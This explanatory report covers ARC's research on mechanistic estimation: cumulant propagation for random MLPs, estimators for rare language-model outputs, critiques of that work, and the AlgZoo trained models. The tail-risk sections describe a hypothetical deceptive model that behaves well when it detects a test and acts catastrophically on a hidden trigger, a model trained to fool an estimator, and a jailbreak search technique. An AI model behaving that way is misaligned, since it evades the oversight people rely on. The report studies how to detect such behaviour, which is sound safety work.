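The basic calculation involves a single ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in neural networks, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the input Z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is

E[max(Z, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The output has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.584. The average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.058, nearly 15 per cent of the answer. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples, whereas the integral gives the exact value.

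A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates layers of such units with linear maps, which multiply the values by a matrix of weights. After one layer the values are no longer normal, since many of them are exactly 0, and in deeper networks there is usually no practical way to compute the answer exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, approximate it by carrying summary statistics forward from layer to layer. Their simpler algorithms include covariance propagation, which tracks the mean of every unit, in a vector μ, and the covariance of every pair, in a matrix Σ. At each layer it does the following:

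1. It applies the weight matrix W. The means become Wμ and the covariances become WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error of its own.
2. It treats the values entering the ReLUs as jointly normal, and finds each unit's new mean and variance with an integral like the one above. For an input with mean m and standard deviation σ, the new mean is mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value.
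3. It estimates the new covariance of each pair of different units by multiplying the old covariance by the average slope of each unit. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so its average slope is the probability that it is active.

After the last weight matrix, the algorithm returns the means.

Steps 2 and 3 are approximate. The values entering a ReLU are sums of many weakly related terms, so in a wide random network they are only approximately normal. Step 3 keeps only the first term of an infinite series in powers of the old covariance. The series comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes the ReLU as a sum of polynomials chosen so that the first few give the best fit when its input is normally distributed.

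This shortcut introduces little error in a wide random network. At width 256, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/16. For two standard normal inputs with that covariance, the first term gives 0.0156 and the full series gives 0.0159, a difference of about 2 per cent. The shortcut would be much less accurate for a unit paired with itself, where the covariance is 1 and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. That error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so step 2 calculates the variances separately.

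Cumulant propagation extends the method to more detailed statistics. Means are first-order cumulants and covariances are second-order ones. Third-order cumulants describe a joint lopsidedness among three units that can't be seen in any pair of them. For a normal distribution, every cumulant of third or higher order is zero, so tracking these orders corrects for the assumption of normality in step 2. The algorithm drops almost all cumulants above a chosen maximum order K. The number to track rises quickly with K. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and more than 4 billion fourth-order ones, if different orderings of the same units are counted separately.

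Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed cumulant propagation in 2022 as a way to estimate how often a circuit returns 1. Their version took advice on which correlations to track as an input, and it often returned impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1. Researchers outside ARC had also worked on the idea. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU to Frey and Hinton in 1999. They also credit Fischer and others, who described cumulant propagation for MLPs in a physics journal in 2022 and used covariances to train small image classifiers. ARC's contribution was to extend the method to arbitrarily high order and analyse its error.

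### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

ARC first tried the matching sampling principle on a geometric problem. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space divides the space into a positive and a negative half, and the problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k positive halves. This is also the probability that a random input activates all k units in a one-layer ReLU network.

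If the conditions were independent, the answer would be 2⁻ᵏ. But two conditions whose directions are 60 degrees apart both hold in a third of the space, not a quarter, and a large set of random directions has many small departures from independence like this. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time, replacing the result after each step with the closest low-degree polynomial. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly.

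Ordinary regression would be too slow, because it would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, while sampling takes 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, these differ by a factor of 10,000. Using Hermite polynomials reduced the running time to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling, so the algorithm is faster than sampling in high dimensions unless the tolerance ε is extremely small.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to any quantity of the form

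E_x[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)],

where F is a simple function and c₁, …, c_k are random. In the halfspace problem, each factor is 1 if the point is on the positive side of a direction and 0 otherwise. In random 3-SAT, each factor is a logical clause on three variables, and the average gives the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the default guess is (7/8)ᵏ. The permanent of a matrix, a sum of products with one entry from each row and column, also has this form.

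ARC calls its algorithms for these problems deduction–projection estimators. They multiply in one factor exactly (deduction), then simplify the result before it becomes unmanageable (projection). The remaining factors are random, but their distribution is known, so the algorithm can use linear algebra to identify which features of the current result are likely to affect the final average. It keeps those features, and the most important feature it discards determines the worst-case error.

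This method roughly matches or beats sampling on random halfspaces and random 3-SAT, ignoring logarithmic factors. ARC is further behind on permanents of random matrices with entries 0 and 1. In 2025 it listed permanents among the problems it had solved, but that result was for matrices with entries 1 and −1, where ARC has since noted that matching sampling is trivial. The method also relies on considerable symmetry in the problem, which trained networks may lack. Hilton, Wilson Wu and Winer wrote up the details in internal notes, which ARC has posted in place of a paper.

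### Wide random networks

ARC's strongest result of this kind concerns MLPs with random weights, L hidden layers of n units each, and standard normal inputs. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and estimates that network's average output. Wu and colleagues prove how long each version of the algorithm takes to reduce the squared error, averaged over random choices of weights, to about ε².

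| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | n/ε², when ε² is at most about 1/n² |

All three times are up to a constant factor, for a fixed number of layers. One run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, because the weight matrix has n² entries. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the squared error to about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs, or nᴷ⁺² operations, to reach the same accuracy, so the basic algorithm is n times faster. Slightly higher accuracy, however, requires tracking cumulants up to order K + 1, which takes n times more operations and removes this advantage. Because the theorem covers every tolerance, it guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling. The factorised version stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, which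 saves a further factor of n and makes it faster than sampling even in the worst case.

These proofs hold in the limit of very wide networks, and they assume that the nonlinear functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not. The authors think the proofs would extend to ReLU with more work. To test the algorithm at realistic widths, they ran it on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared the results with averages over about 17 billion samples.

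| Hidden layers (width 256) | Best algorithms against sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, an established method that spreads its samples evenly, was at most about 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

Most of the experiments checked predictions that the team had already derived. The team predicted that the squared error would fall as 1/nᴷ, and in wide networks it did. The analysis had also shown that the algorithm must treat repeated units separately, because otherwise it makes errors such as giving a variance of 0.25 when the correct value is 0.341. When the team removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, as predicted.

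The effect of depth was harder to derive. From a rough analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error for a network of depth L and width n is at most c_K(L/n)ᴷ, where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements roughly agree. When K = 4, going from 2 hidden layers to 8 makes this bound 256 times larger, whereas sampling does not get less accurate with depth. A network twice as deep would have to be twice as wide to keep the same bound. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when a network is narrow and the required accuracy keeps rising.

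The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because operations that add little to the count take up most of the time. The team expects that better code would fix this.

The result closest to ARC's purpose concerns rare events. The team changed the last unit so that it returned 1 only when its input exceeded 3, which made the average output a small probability. With the same amount of computation as the mechanistic estimate, sampling allowed 5,695 runs, which provide almost no information about events much rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower than one in 5,695, or about two in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

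This is evidence that a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. But the event here is a large output from a network with random weights, not a behaviour hidden by training. A random network has no structure for an explanation to describe, so the explanation π is empty. The experiment therefore tests the estimator but not the search for explanations, which is the part of the programme that Christiano thinks more likely than not to fail.

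In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training, and the "inductive step" would update the explanation each time training changes them. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a lot, and an algorithm that drops them will then give inaccurate estimates. ARC has made some progress on small trained networks, but it has no general method for the inductive step.

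### Who can build the next estimator

The work on definitions mostly had to be done in order. ARC had to state the matching sampling principle before anyone could notice that an explanation could contain the answer, and nobody could repair the principle with random contexts until someone had noticed this. The algorithms had to wait too. ARC had the outline of cumulant propagation in 2022, but by its own account it found the details that make the method accurate only because it set out to beat sampling, about three years later.

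Winer considers the work very easy to share among academics because the target is fixed, so people can work on different architectures at the same time. Each academic community already understands its own class of functions. The many available problems include narrow MLPs, random transformers and cellular automata. Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are probably much harder, and ARC thinks that solving them might bring it close to a general method.

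Most of these problems need theorists. In the halfspace problem, the obvious algorithm was too slow until someone found a better way to represent the polynomials. In the MLP problem, the error analysis led to the corrections that made the algorithm work. An experimenter running the uncorrected version would have seen that the error did not fall with width and might have guessed why, but would still have needed much the same mathematics to fix it at every order. This fits ARC's preference for recruits with a theoretical background.

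Experiments can still save theorists time by helping them decide whether a proof is worth finishing. In 2025 ARC had shown empirically that its MLP algorithm could compete with sampling while the proof was only a sketch. Good programmers can also improve an estimator without proving anything about it, and ARC has since opened the random-network problem to them through a public contest.

However many academics take on ARC's problems, its five-person core team has to review their results. Winer writes that ARC still learns "new and important lessons" from each new architecture, so the team would need to read every solution, judge whether it is mechanistic and work out what it means for the general theory.

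An engineer could speed up the slow code with much less supervision. Wu and colleagues did not write specialised routines for symmetric arrays of cumulants, so their code performs redundant operations, which they left out of their operation count. Faster routines would show whether the theoretical advantage holds on real hardware, but ARC does not need them to start work on trained networks.

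## The language-model experiment on rare outputs

Before ARC turned to random networks, it tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained language models. Gabriel Wu, a Harvard undergraduate visiting ARC, ran the main experiment with Hilton in 2024. He is not the Wilson Wu who worked on random MLPs. Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared methods based on ARC's ideas with the best sampling methods they could devise, and the sampling methods performed better.

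### The case for estimating tail risk

Mark Xu explained the reasons for this work in a post that the Alignment Research Center published in September 2024. He argued that a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will sometimes fail to detect one, however good it is at this. Perhaps once in a trillion inputs, it will take a catastrophic action in pursuit of its real goal. A benign model would take such actions far less often, because they are complicated and a model is very unlikely to produce one by accident. Even a quite crude estimator of their probability could therefore tell the two models apart.

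Xu proposed starting from a distribution over inputs and estimating, layer by layer, the distribution of activations (the network's internal values) it produces. Covariance propagation is a simple version of this method. Another version describes the activations as sums of independent features, much as sparse autoencoders do in interpretability research. Researchers usually fit sparse autoencoders to sampled activations. These samples are unlikely to include a catastrophe, so the autoencoders could easily miss a feature that matters only in catastrophes. Xu's version would calculate the fit from the distribution itself instead of from samples.

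He also thought that working layer by layer was fundamentally flawed. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and pass on both x and the answer. The second layer then computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always returns 1. But a layer-by-layer estimator doesn't track how the first answer depends on x, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates 0.5. Modelling all the layers together would avoid this error, but a reasonable estimate would sometimes have to allow for combinations of activations that no input can produce. That estimate could be badly wrong if the network checks its own activations for consistency.

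Xu invited theorists and experimenters to work on the problem. He also said that in ARC's own experiments, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

### Six thousand rare tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, replaced the catastrophe with something easy to define. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The "catastrophe" is that one particular token, such as "tree", gets the highest score. For a model M, an input distribution D and a target token t, the quantity to estimate is

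q = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight input distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words, and others imitate fragments of Python code. In all eight, each token is drawn independently, so the inputs rarely make sense as text. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This gave 6,144 estimation problems.

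Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once, on average, in that many random inputs. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each distribution, which is still a small sample for the rarest targets.

| True probability | Expected appearances in 2³² runs | Relative standard error |
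|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

A target with probability 10⁻⁹ might well appear twice or six times, so even a perfect estimate could seem wrong by a factor of two. This matters less when the estimators miss by a factor of ten or more, as they often did, but it means the experiment cannot separate two good methods on the very rarest targets.

### Searching for inputs

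Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution, under which the rare event is common, and corrects for the change by weighting each draw. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and r(x) under the new one, it counts as p(x)/r(x) if it produces the event and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the event's original probability, as long as the new distribution can produce every input that could cause the event under the original one.

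Suppose an input has three tokens, each equally likely to be any of 100, and exactly one sequence produces the target. The target's probability is then 10⁻⁶. If the new distribution picks the right token half the time at each position, an eighth of the draws produce the target. Each of these counts as 10⁻⁶/(1/8) = 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the rest count as zero, so the average is 10⁻⁶. A hundred draws give a decent estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions.

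The method can also fail badly. Suppose a second sequence, with a different token at every position, also produces the target. The true probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the second sequence appears only about once in eight million draws from the new distribution. Nearly every run of 65,536 draws will miss it and give an estimate of half the true probability. The rare run that includes it will give an estimate about sixty times too high.

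Wu and Hilton's first version of importance sampling keeps the tokens independent and changes how likely each one is:

1. It runs the model on some inputs and calculates the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each input token. The gradient predicts roughly how much the logit would rise if another token took that place.
2. It averages these predictions to give every token v a score sᵢ(v) at each position i.
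3. It multiplies the original probability of v at position i by exp(sᵢ(v)/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens.
4. It draws inputs from the new distribution and uses them to refine the scores.

This works well if each token contributes separately to the target's logit. It would miss a target that appears only when, say, the first and last tokens are the same.

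Their second version scores whole sequences, with r(x) proportional to p(x) exp(z(x)/T), where z(x) is the target's logit. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to take a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to r(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from greedy coordinate gradient, a technique for finding prompts that make a chatbot break its rules.

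### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from its internal values. The simpler one, which they treated as a baseline, measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It fits a normal distribution to the gaps and uses the tail to estimate the probability that the target has the highest logit. If the target trails by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap must shrink by five standard deviations to close. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

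The trouble is that two distributions can look much the same in the middle and differ enormously in the tails. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom is bell-shaped too, but with the same mean and standard deviation it gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, more than two thousand times higher. Hilton has explained that the team first tried to model the logits as normal and found that this described the tails badly. Splitting the logits into two parts turned out to be the useful step, and it became the basis of their better method, quadratic logit decomposition:

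1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations in its final hidden layer, just before the last matrix turns them into logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the components of the activations are uncorrelated in the sample and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
3. Find a direction that points towards the nearest activation that would produce the target. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
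4. Pair every a with every b to make n² synthetic activations.
5. Return the fraction of these that would produce the target.

The 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, as many as the real runs used to compute the true probabilities. For any remainder b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. The method can therefore sort the values of a once and count how many fall inside the interval for each b, instead of checking every activation.

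This applies the presumption of independence. Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines that square. Recombination also has a more basic limit, which is that it cannot produce a value of *a* larger than any in the sample, even if the target requires one. If the outcome depends on *a* alone, the *n*² combinations contain no more information about it than the original *n* samples.

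### Importance sampling wins

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is larger for underestimates, which makes sense when the event is a catastrophe. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 3.6 and 94.4.

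Importance sampling often returns an estimate of 0 because it finds no input that produces the target, and an estimate of 0 has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, which turns an estimate of 0 into b, a small positive number. They chose a, b and c for each method, model and distribution to minimise the loss. When adjusting the estimate for a token, they fitted these values on the other tokens, so that the token's true probability did not affect the adjustment.

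After this adjustment, both versions of importance sampling had lower average losses than quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes, and quadratic logit decomposition clearly beat naive sampling. The normal-distribution baseline did little better than naive sampling, which at these probabilities amounts to guessing the same constant for every target. Importance sampling with independent tokens did better on the smaller models and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results varied considerably between input distributions.

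The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, calling it ARC's first empirical paper. A year later, Hilton said that black-box methods were in the lead, although he granted that the "black-box" label was a little arbitrary when those methods used gradients.

### Why ARC kept the losing approach

ARC's main reason was that importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, and sometimes nobody can. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the SHA-256 hash of a given input takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash. An importance sampler would therefore find nothing and return 0. Treating the 256 output bits as fair coin tosses still gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

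Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is a form of adversarial training. The method finds bad inputs and the training changes what the model does on them, so it cannot remove a failure whose inputs the search never finds. Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any method of searching for inputs, so in principle training with it could remove such failures.

These are good reasons to want a white-box method, but they give little support to quadratic logit decomposition. That method starts from 65,536 ordinary inputs and looks only at the last layer. If none of those inputs contains the hidden trigger, the values the trigger would produce may be missing from both lists of parts, and recombining the parts will not create them. Hilton said he wanted later methods to use the intermediate layers much more. Strictly speaking, the method is not mechanistic by ARC's present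 standard, because it takes correlations from a sample and assumes they hold in general.

In his October 2025 talk, Hilton described the next step as "going back to basics". Black-box methods were still ahead, though the team had theoretical grounds for expecting white-box methods to outperform them eventually. A mechanistic method would have to find and use all the structure in a trained transformer, so the team started with random networks, which have none. This change of direction led to the matching sampling principle. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) called the resulting progress the fastest he had seen since his internship in 2022. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers.

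### Matolcsi's objections

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who had contributed some of the theory behind the experiment. Matolcsi saw the experiment's result as evidence against ARC's ideas, though not conclusive, and doubted that low-probability estimation would ever become useful in the form ARC wanted.

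His first concern is which inputs the estimate should cover. Suppose ARC finds that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely false, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are assumed to be independent, the probability of all three appearing together is 8 × 10⁻¹². As in the earlier example of a hidden cue, this could be far too low. But here any link between the properties comes from how people write prompts, so an analysis of the model's weights may not reveal it.

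ARC answers that the estimate only has to account for what the model's weights represent. The explanation needs to include a link between unkindness and falsehood only if the weights represent one. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up the method's everyday uses. For example, a company would like to know how often customers will provoke its chatbot into strange behaviour, but the chatbot's weights usually don't represent that information.

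The estimates could still serve as a training signal in the kind of adversarial training over distributions that ARC has in mind. Matolcsi thinks this is promising and that experiments with far simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. But he doubts that anyone could describe a distribution of realistic inputs, let alone guess which one would contain the trigger. The estimator would also have to be very reliable, or training might teach the model to fool the estimator.

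Hilton's talk contains a partial reply. A tester who cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032 can randomise details such as the president's name. Most of the results will look fake, but the test only needs some that the model treats as real. Each extra detail makes a convincing combination rarer, so the tester would need low-probability estimation.

This does not help with the factors of RSA-2048. Random guessing would produce them with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and as Matolcsi points out, even a perfect estimate of that probability would be useless for training. Hilton suggested specifying the distribution indirectly, for instance as "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without having to produce such an input. This could work if an estimator could use such a description, but the methods in the experiment could not.

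Matolcsi's most serious doubt is whether anyone can make such estimates at all. His example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a death threat. The chatbot could arrive at such a reply in an enormous number of ways, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

Xu argues that ARC can get around this because it only needs to know whether a model will sometimes cause harm deliberately, not how often a harmless model produces an alarming sentence by chance. Any information that makes a model act deliberately comes from training, so an estimator that follows the training process should be able to obtain it with a similar amount of computation. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it would mean for an estimator to have as much information as the training process,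 and still couldn't explain it. He argues that if it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger, ARC is back at its original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Following distributions through the network would not obviously help with that.

That last point seems to me the hardest to answer. The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle addresses only part of it, because the principle doesn't show that anyone can find the explanation. When an audience member raised the related worry that real disasters would involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that ARC's methods would have to cover long outputs and even calls to other programs. He called this "scarily ambitious" and gave it as a reason for working on general theory.

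Wu and Hilton's experiment uses eight simple distributions and stops after one token, so it cannot settle how to choose a distribution or how to handle long outputs.

### Scoring without the answers

Parulekar and Liu, two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, have since revised the experiment's main finding. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), they reran the comparison on the same models, distributions and true probabilities. They objected to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton had made before scoring, because it used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

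Their alternative is a family of losses that stay finite when an estimate is 0. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p,

multiplied by q^(α−2) so that common and rare targets count about equally. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0. The number α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At α = 1.5 the two errors cost about the same, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

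They also corrected a bug in ARC's code for quadratic logit decomposition. When searching for the nearest activation that would produce the target, the code wrongly rejected some points close to the boundary. Fixing this improved the method's results. The table gives unadjusted average losses, and lower is better. The last column shows a new method by Parulekar and Liu.

| Penalty | Layers | Importance sampling (independent tokens) | Importance sampling (random walk) | Quadratic logit decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
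|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on low guesses (α = 2) | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Quadratic logit decomposition now beats both kinds of importance sampling by a wide margin. Importance sampling often returns 0 for the rarest targets, and these failures account for most of its average loss. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, which adds little to its loss when the loss function penalises underestimates more heavily.

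ARC's method is not clearly better, though. The exact losses for importance sampling depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of 0. More importantly, the two papers measure different things. An estimate of 0 still shows that a target is probably very rare, and Wu and Hilton's adjustment turned that information into a sensible number. Their scores therefore measured how informative the estimates were about the true probabilities, while Parulekar and Liu's measure whether a developer could use the estimates without adjustment. A developer could try to fit an adjustment on more common outputs, whose frequencies are easy to measure, but would have to hope that it also holds for much rarer ones.

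None of the methods is very accurate. When α = 1.5, a loss of 17 corresponds to an estimate that is off by a factor of about 100 in either direction, and a loss of 67 to one that is off by a factor of more than 1,000. These losses are averages, which a few very bad estimates can dominate, so typical errors may be smaller.

### Climbing towards the rare event

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies adaptive multilevel splitting, an established technique for simulating rare events, to a language model's activations. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps:

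1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and score each by the target's logit minus that of its strongest rival.
2. Keep the best 40 per cent and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy at random 900 times, rejecting any move that takes its score below the current threshold. A fitted distribution of activations guides these moves, so that the copies spread out but stay plausible.
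4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target has the highest logit, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If 40 per cent survive each round, 23 rounds reach a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method avoids most of the zeros because it never has to find an input.

Multilevel splitting has the best average when underestimates and overestimates are penalised about equally, although it only ties with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. This advantage is less clear when Parulekar and Liu leave out the targets with the noisiest ground-truth probabilities. Multilevel splitting still does best at all three model sizes on targets that appeared between 50 and 200 times in the reference runs, but quadratic logit decomposition does best on the two larger models for the most common targets. Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per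 target as quadratic logit decomposition, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

The result depends on guessing the shape of the tail, just as ARC's normal-distribution baseline did. Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. In a small test on the hexadecimal inputs, 8 per cent of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 92 per cent when using a normal distribution. The random moves can also lead to activations that no input produces, a practical form of the problem that Xu had described in 2024.

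Other groups have studied outputs closer to realistic harms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a fixed query is harmful. They steer the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and reweight them as in importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, Erik Jones and colleagues used the statistics of extreme values in 2025 to forecast from a small test how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger deployment. Both approaches deal with whole answers instead of single tokens, but neither needs the kind of explanation ARC is looking for.

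### What came back to ARC

Gabriel Wu is the clearest example of ARC taking someone on to do experiments. He wrote the code, produced a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted, and also contributed to the theory. His undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), defined the class of methods that ARC later used for random halfspaces and 3-SAT. He developed the definition from Xu's layer-by-layer approach.

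The thesis also reports an experiment on a small recurrent network trained to do an algorithmic task. Gradient descent cannot directly maximise such a network's accuracy, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of its answers, so the gradient is zero. Developers normally minimise a smoother substitute, cross-entropy loss. Wu instead estimated the accuracy from the network's structure and trained the network to raise that estimate, which often made it more accurate than the usual method did. He considered this the first convincing experimental win for deductive estimators over standard machine learning.

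Wu also worked on theory. He was studying mathematics as well as computer science, and half of his thesis is about the philosophy and theory of deductive estimation. The language-model paper, ARC's first empirical one, took time from two of the people ARC could least spare. Hilton, who led ARC for most of that year, was Wu's only co-author, and Christiano contributed before he left for government.

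The experiment had a more limited effect on the theory. It showed that ARC did not yet have a good enough algorithm and helped persuade the team to study simpler networks. It couldn't have changed the team's view of white-box methods in general by much, because the case for those methods rests on triggers that no search can find, and the experiment included none.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge a grant and their anonymous reviewers but nobody at ARC, so their work probably used few of ARC's resources. ARC had published its code and a well-defined task, which was enough for two outsiders to find a bug, question the scoring and propose a new method. They haven't really joined ARC's programme, because their method samples from a fitted distribution and doesn't explain why a model produces a rare output. Their corrections also came 21 months after the original paper, and ARC had moved on to other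 work long before then. An experimental researcher who had stayed at ARC to maintain the benchmark might have found the bug while the team was still deciding how to interpret the result.

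## Trained networks: small test models and the search for structure

The weights of a random network have no learned structure, so an estimator can treat whatever it doesn't track as noise. This is no longer safe after training, which can create structure that the estimator misses. Suppose three units in a layer output a, b and c, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made c always equal to ab. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as those of three unrelated coin tosses. If the network's output is the product abc, an estimator that tracks only means and covariances puts the average at 0, but the true average is 1.

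Tracking one third-order cumulant would fix the error, but a wide layer has millions of them. The explanation π is meant to specify which ones the estimator should track.

ARC doesn't yet know what form this advice should take. In an ARC overview, Winer's best guess is some kind of compression. A strange set of weights may be a typical draw from some other distribution, and an estimator that works on average for that distribution should then work for those weights. In the example, the advice would be to treat the third unit as the product of the other two. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is a harder case. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines every weight, but running it means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster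 to run.

Winer calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" and says this is because ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. Winer says a good toy example would be "a huge win".

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released some of the trained networks on which it had been looking for such examples. The collection, *AlgZoo*, contains transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs, which read a sequence one item at a time) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Each model is trained on one of four tasks: finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, finding the median, finding the median's position, or solving a longest-cycle problem.

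These tasks avoid the "Barack Obama" problem. Their inputs come from a known distribution and the right answers are computed from those inputs, so explaining why a model does well requires no facts about the outside world.

ARC defines an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, in practice, its accuracy. It checks whether the estimate does as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, and uses surprise accounting to judge whether the explanation is a full understanding. Matching sampling is usually the easier standard to meet, and ARC has increasingly concentrated on it.

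ARC has spent longest on the second-largest-number family. A model with d hidden neurons reads n numbers x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ as follows:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W^hh hₜ + W^hi xₜ)

scores = W^oh hₙ

The position with the highest score is the model's answer. The three matrices contain d² + d + nd parameters.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
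| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully explained |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less explained; roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that competes with sampling |

### The ten-parameter model

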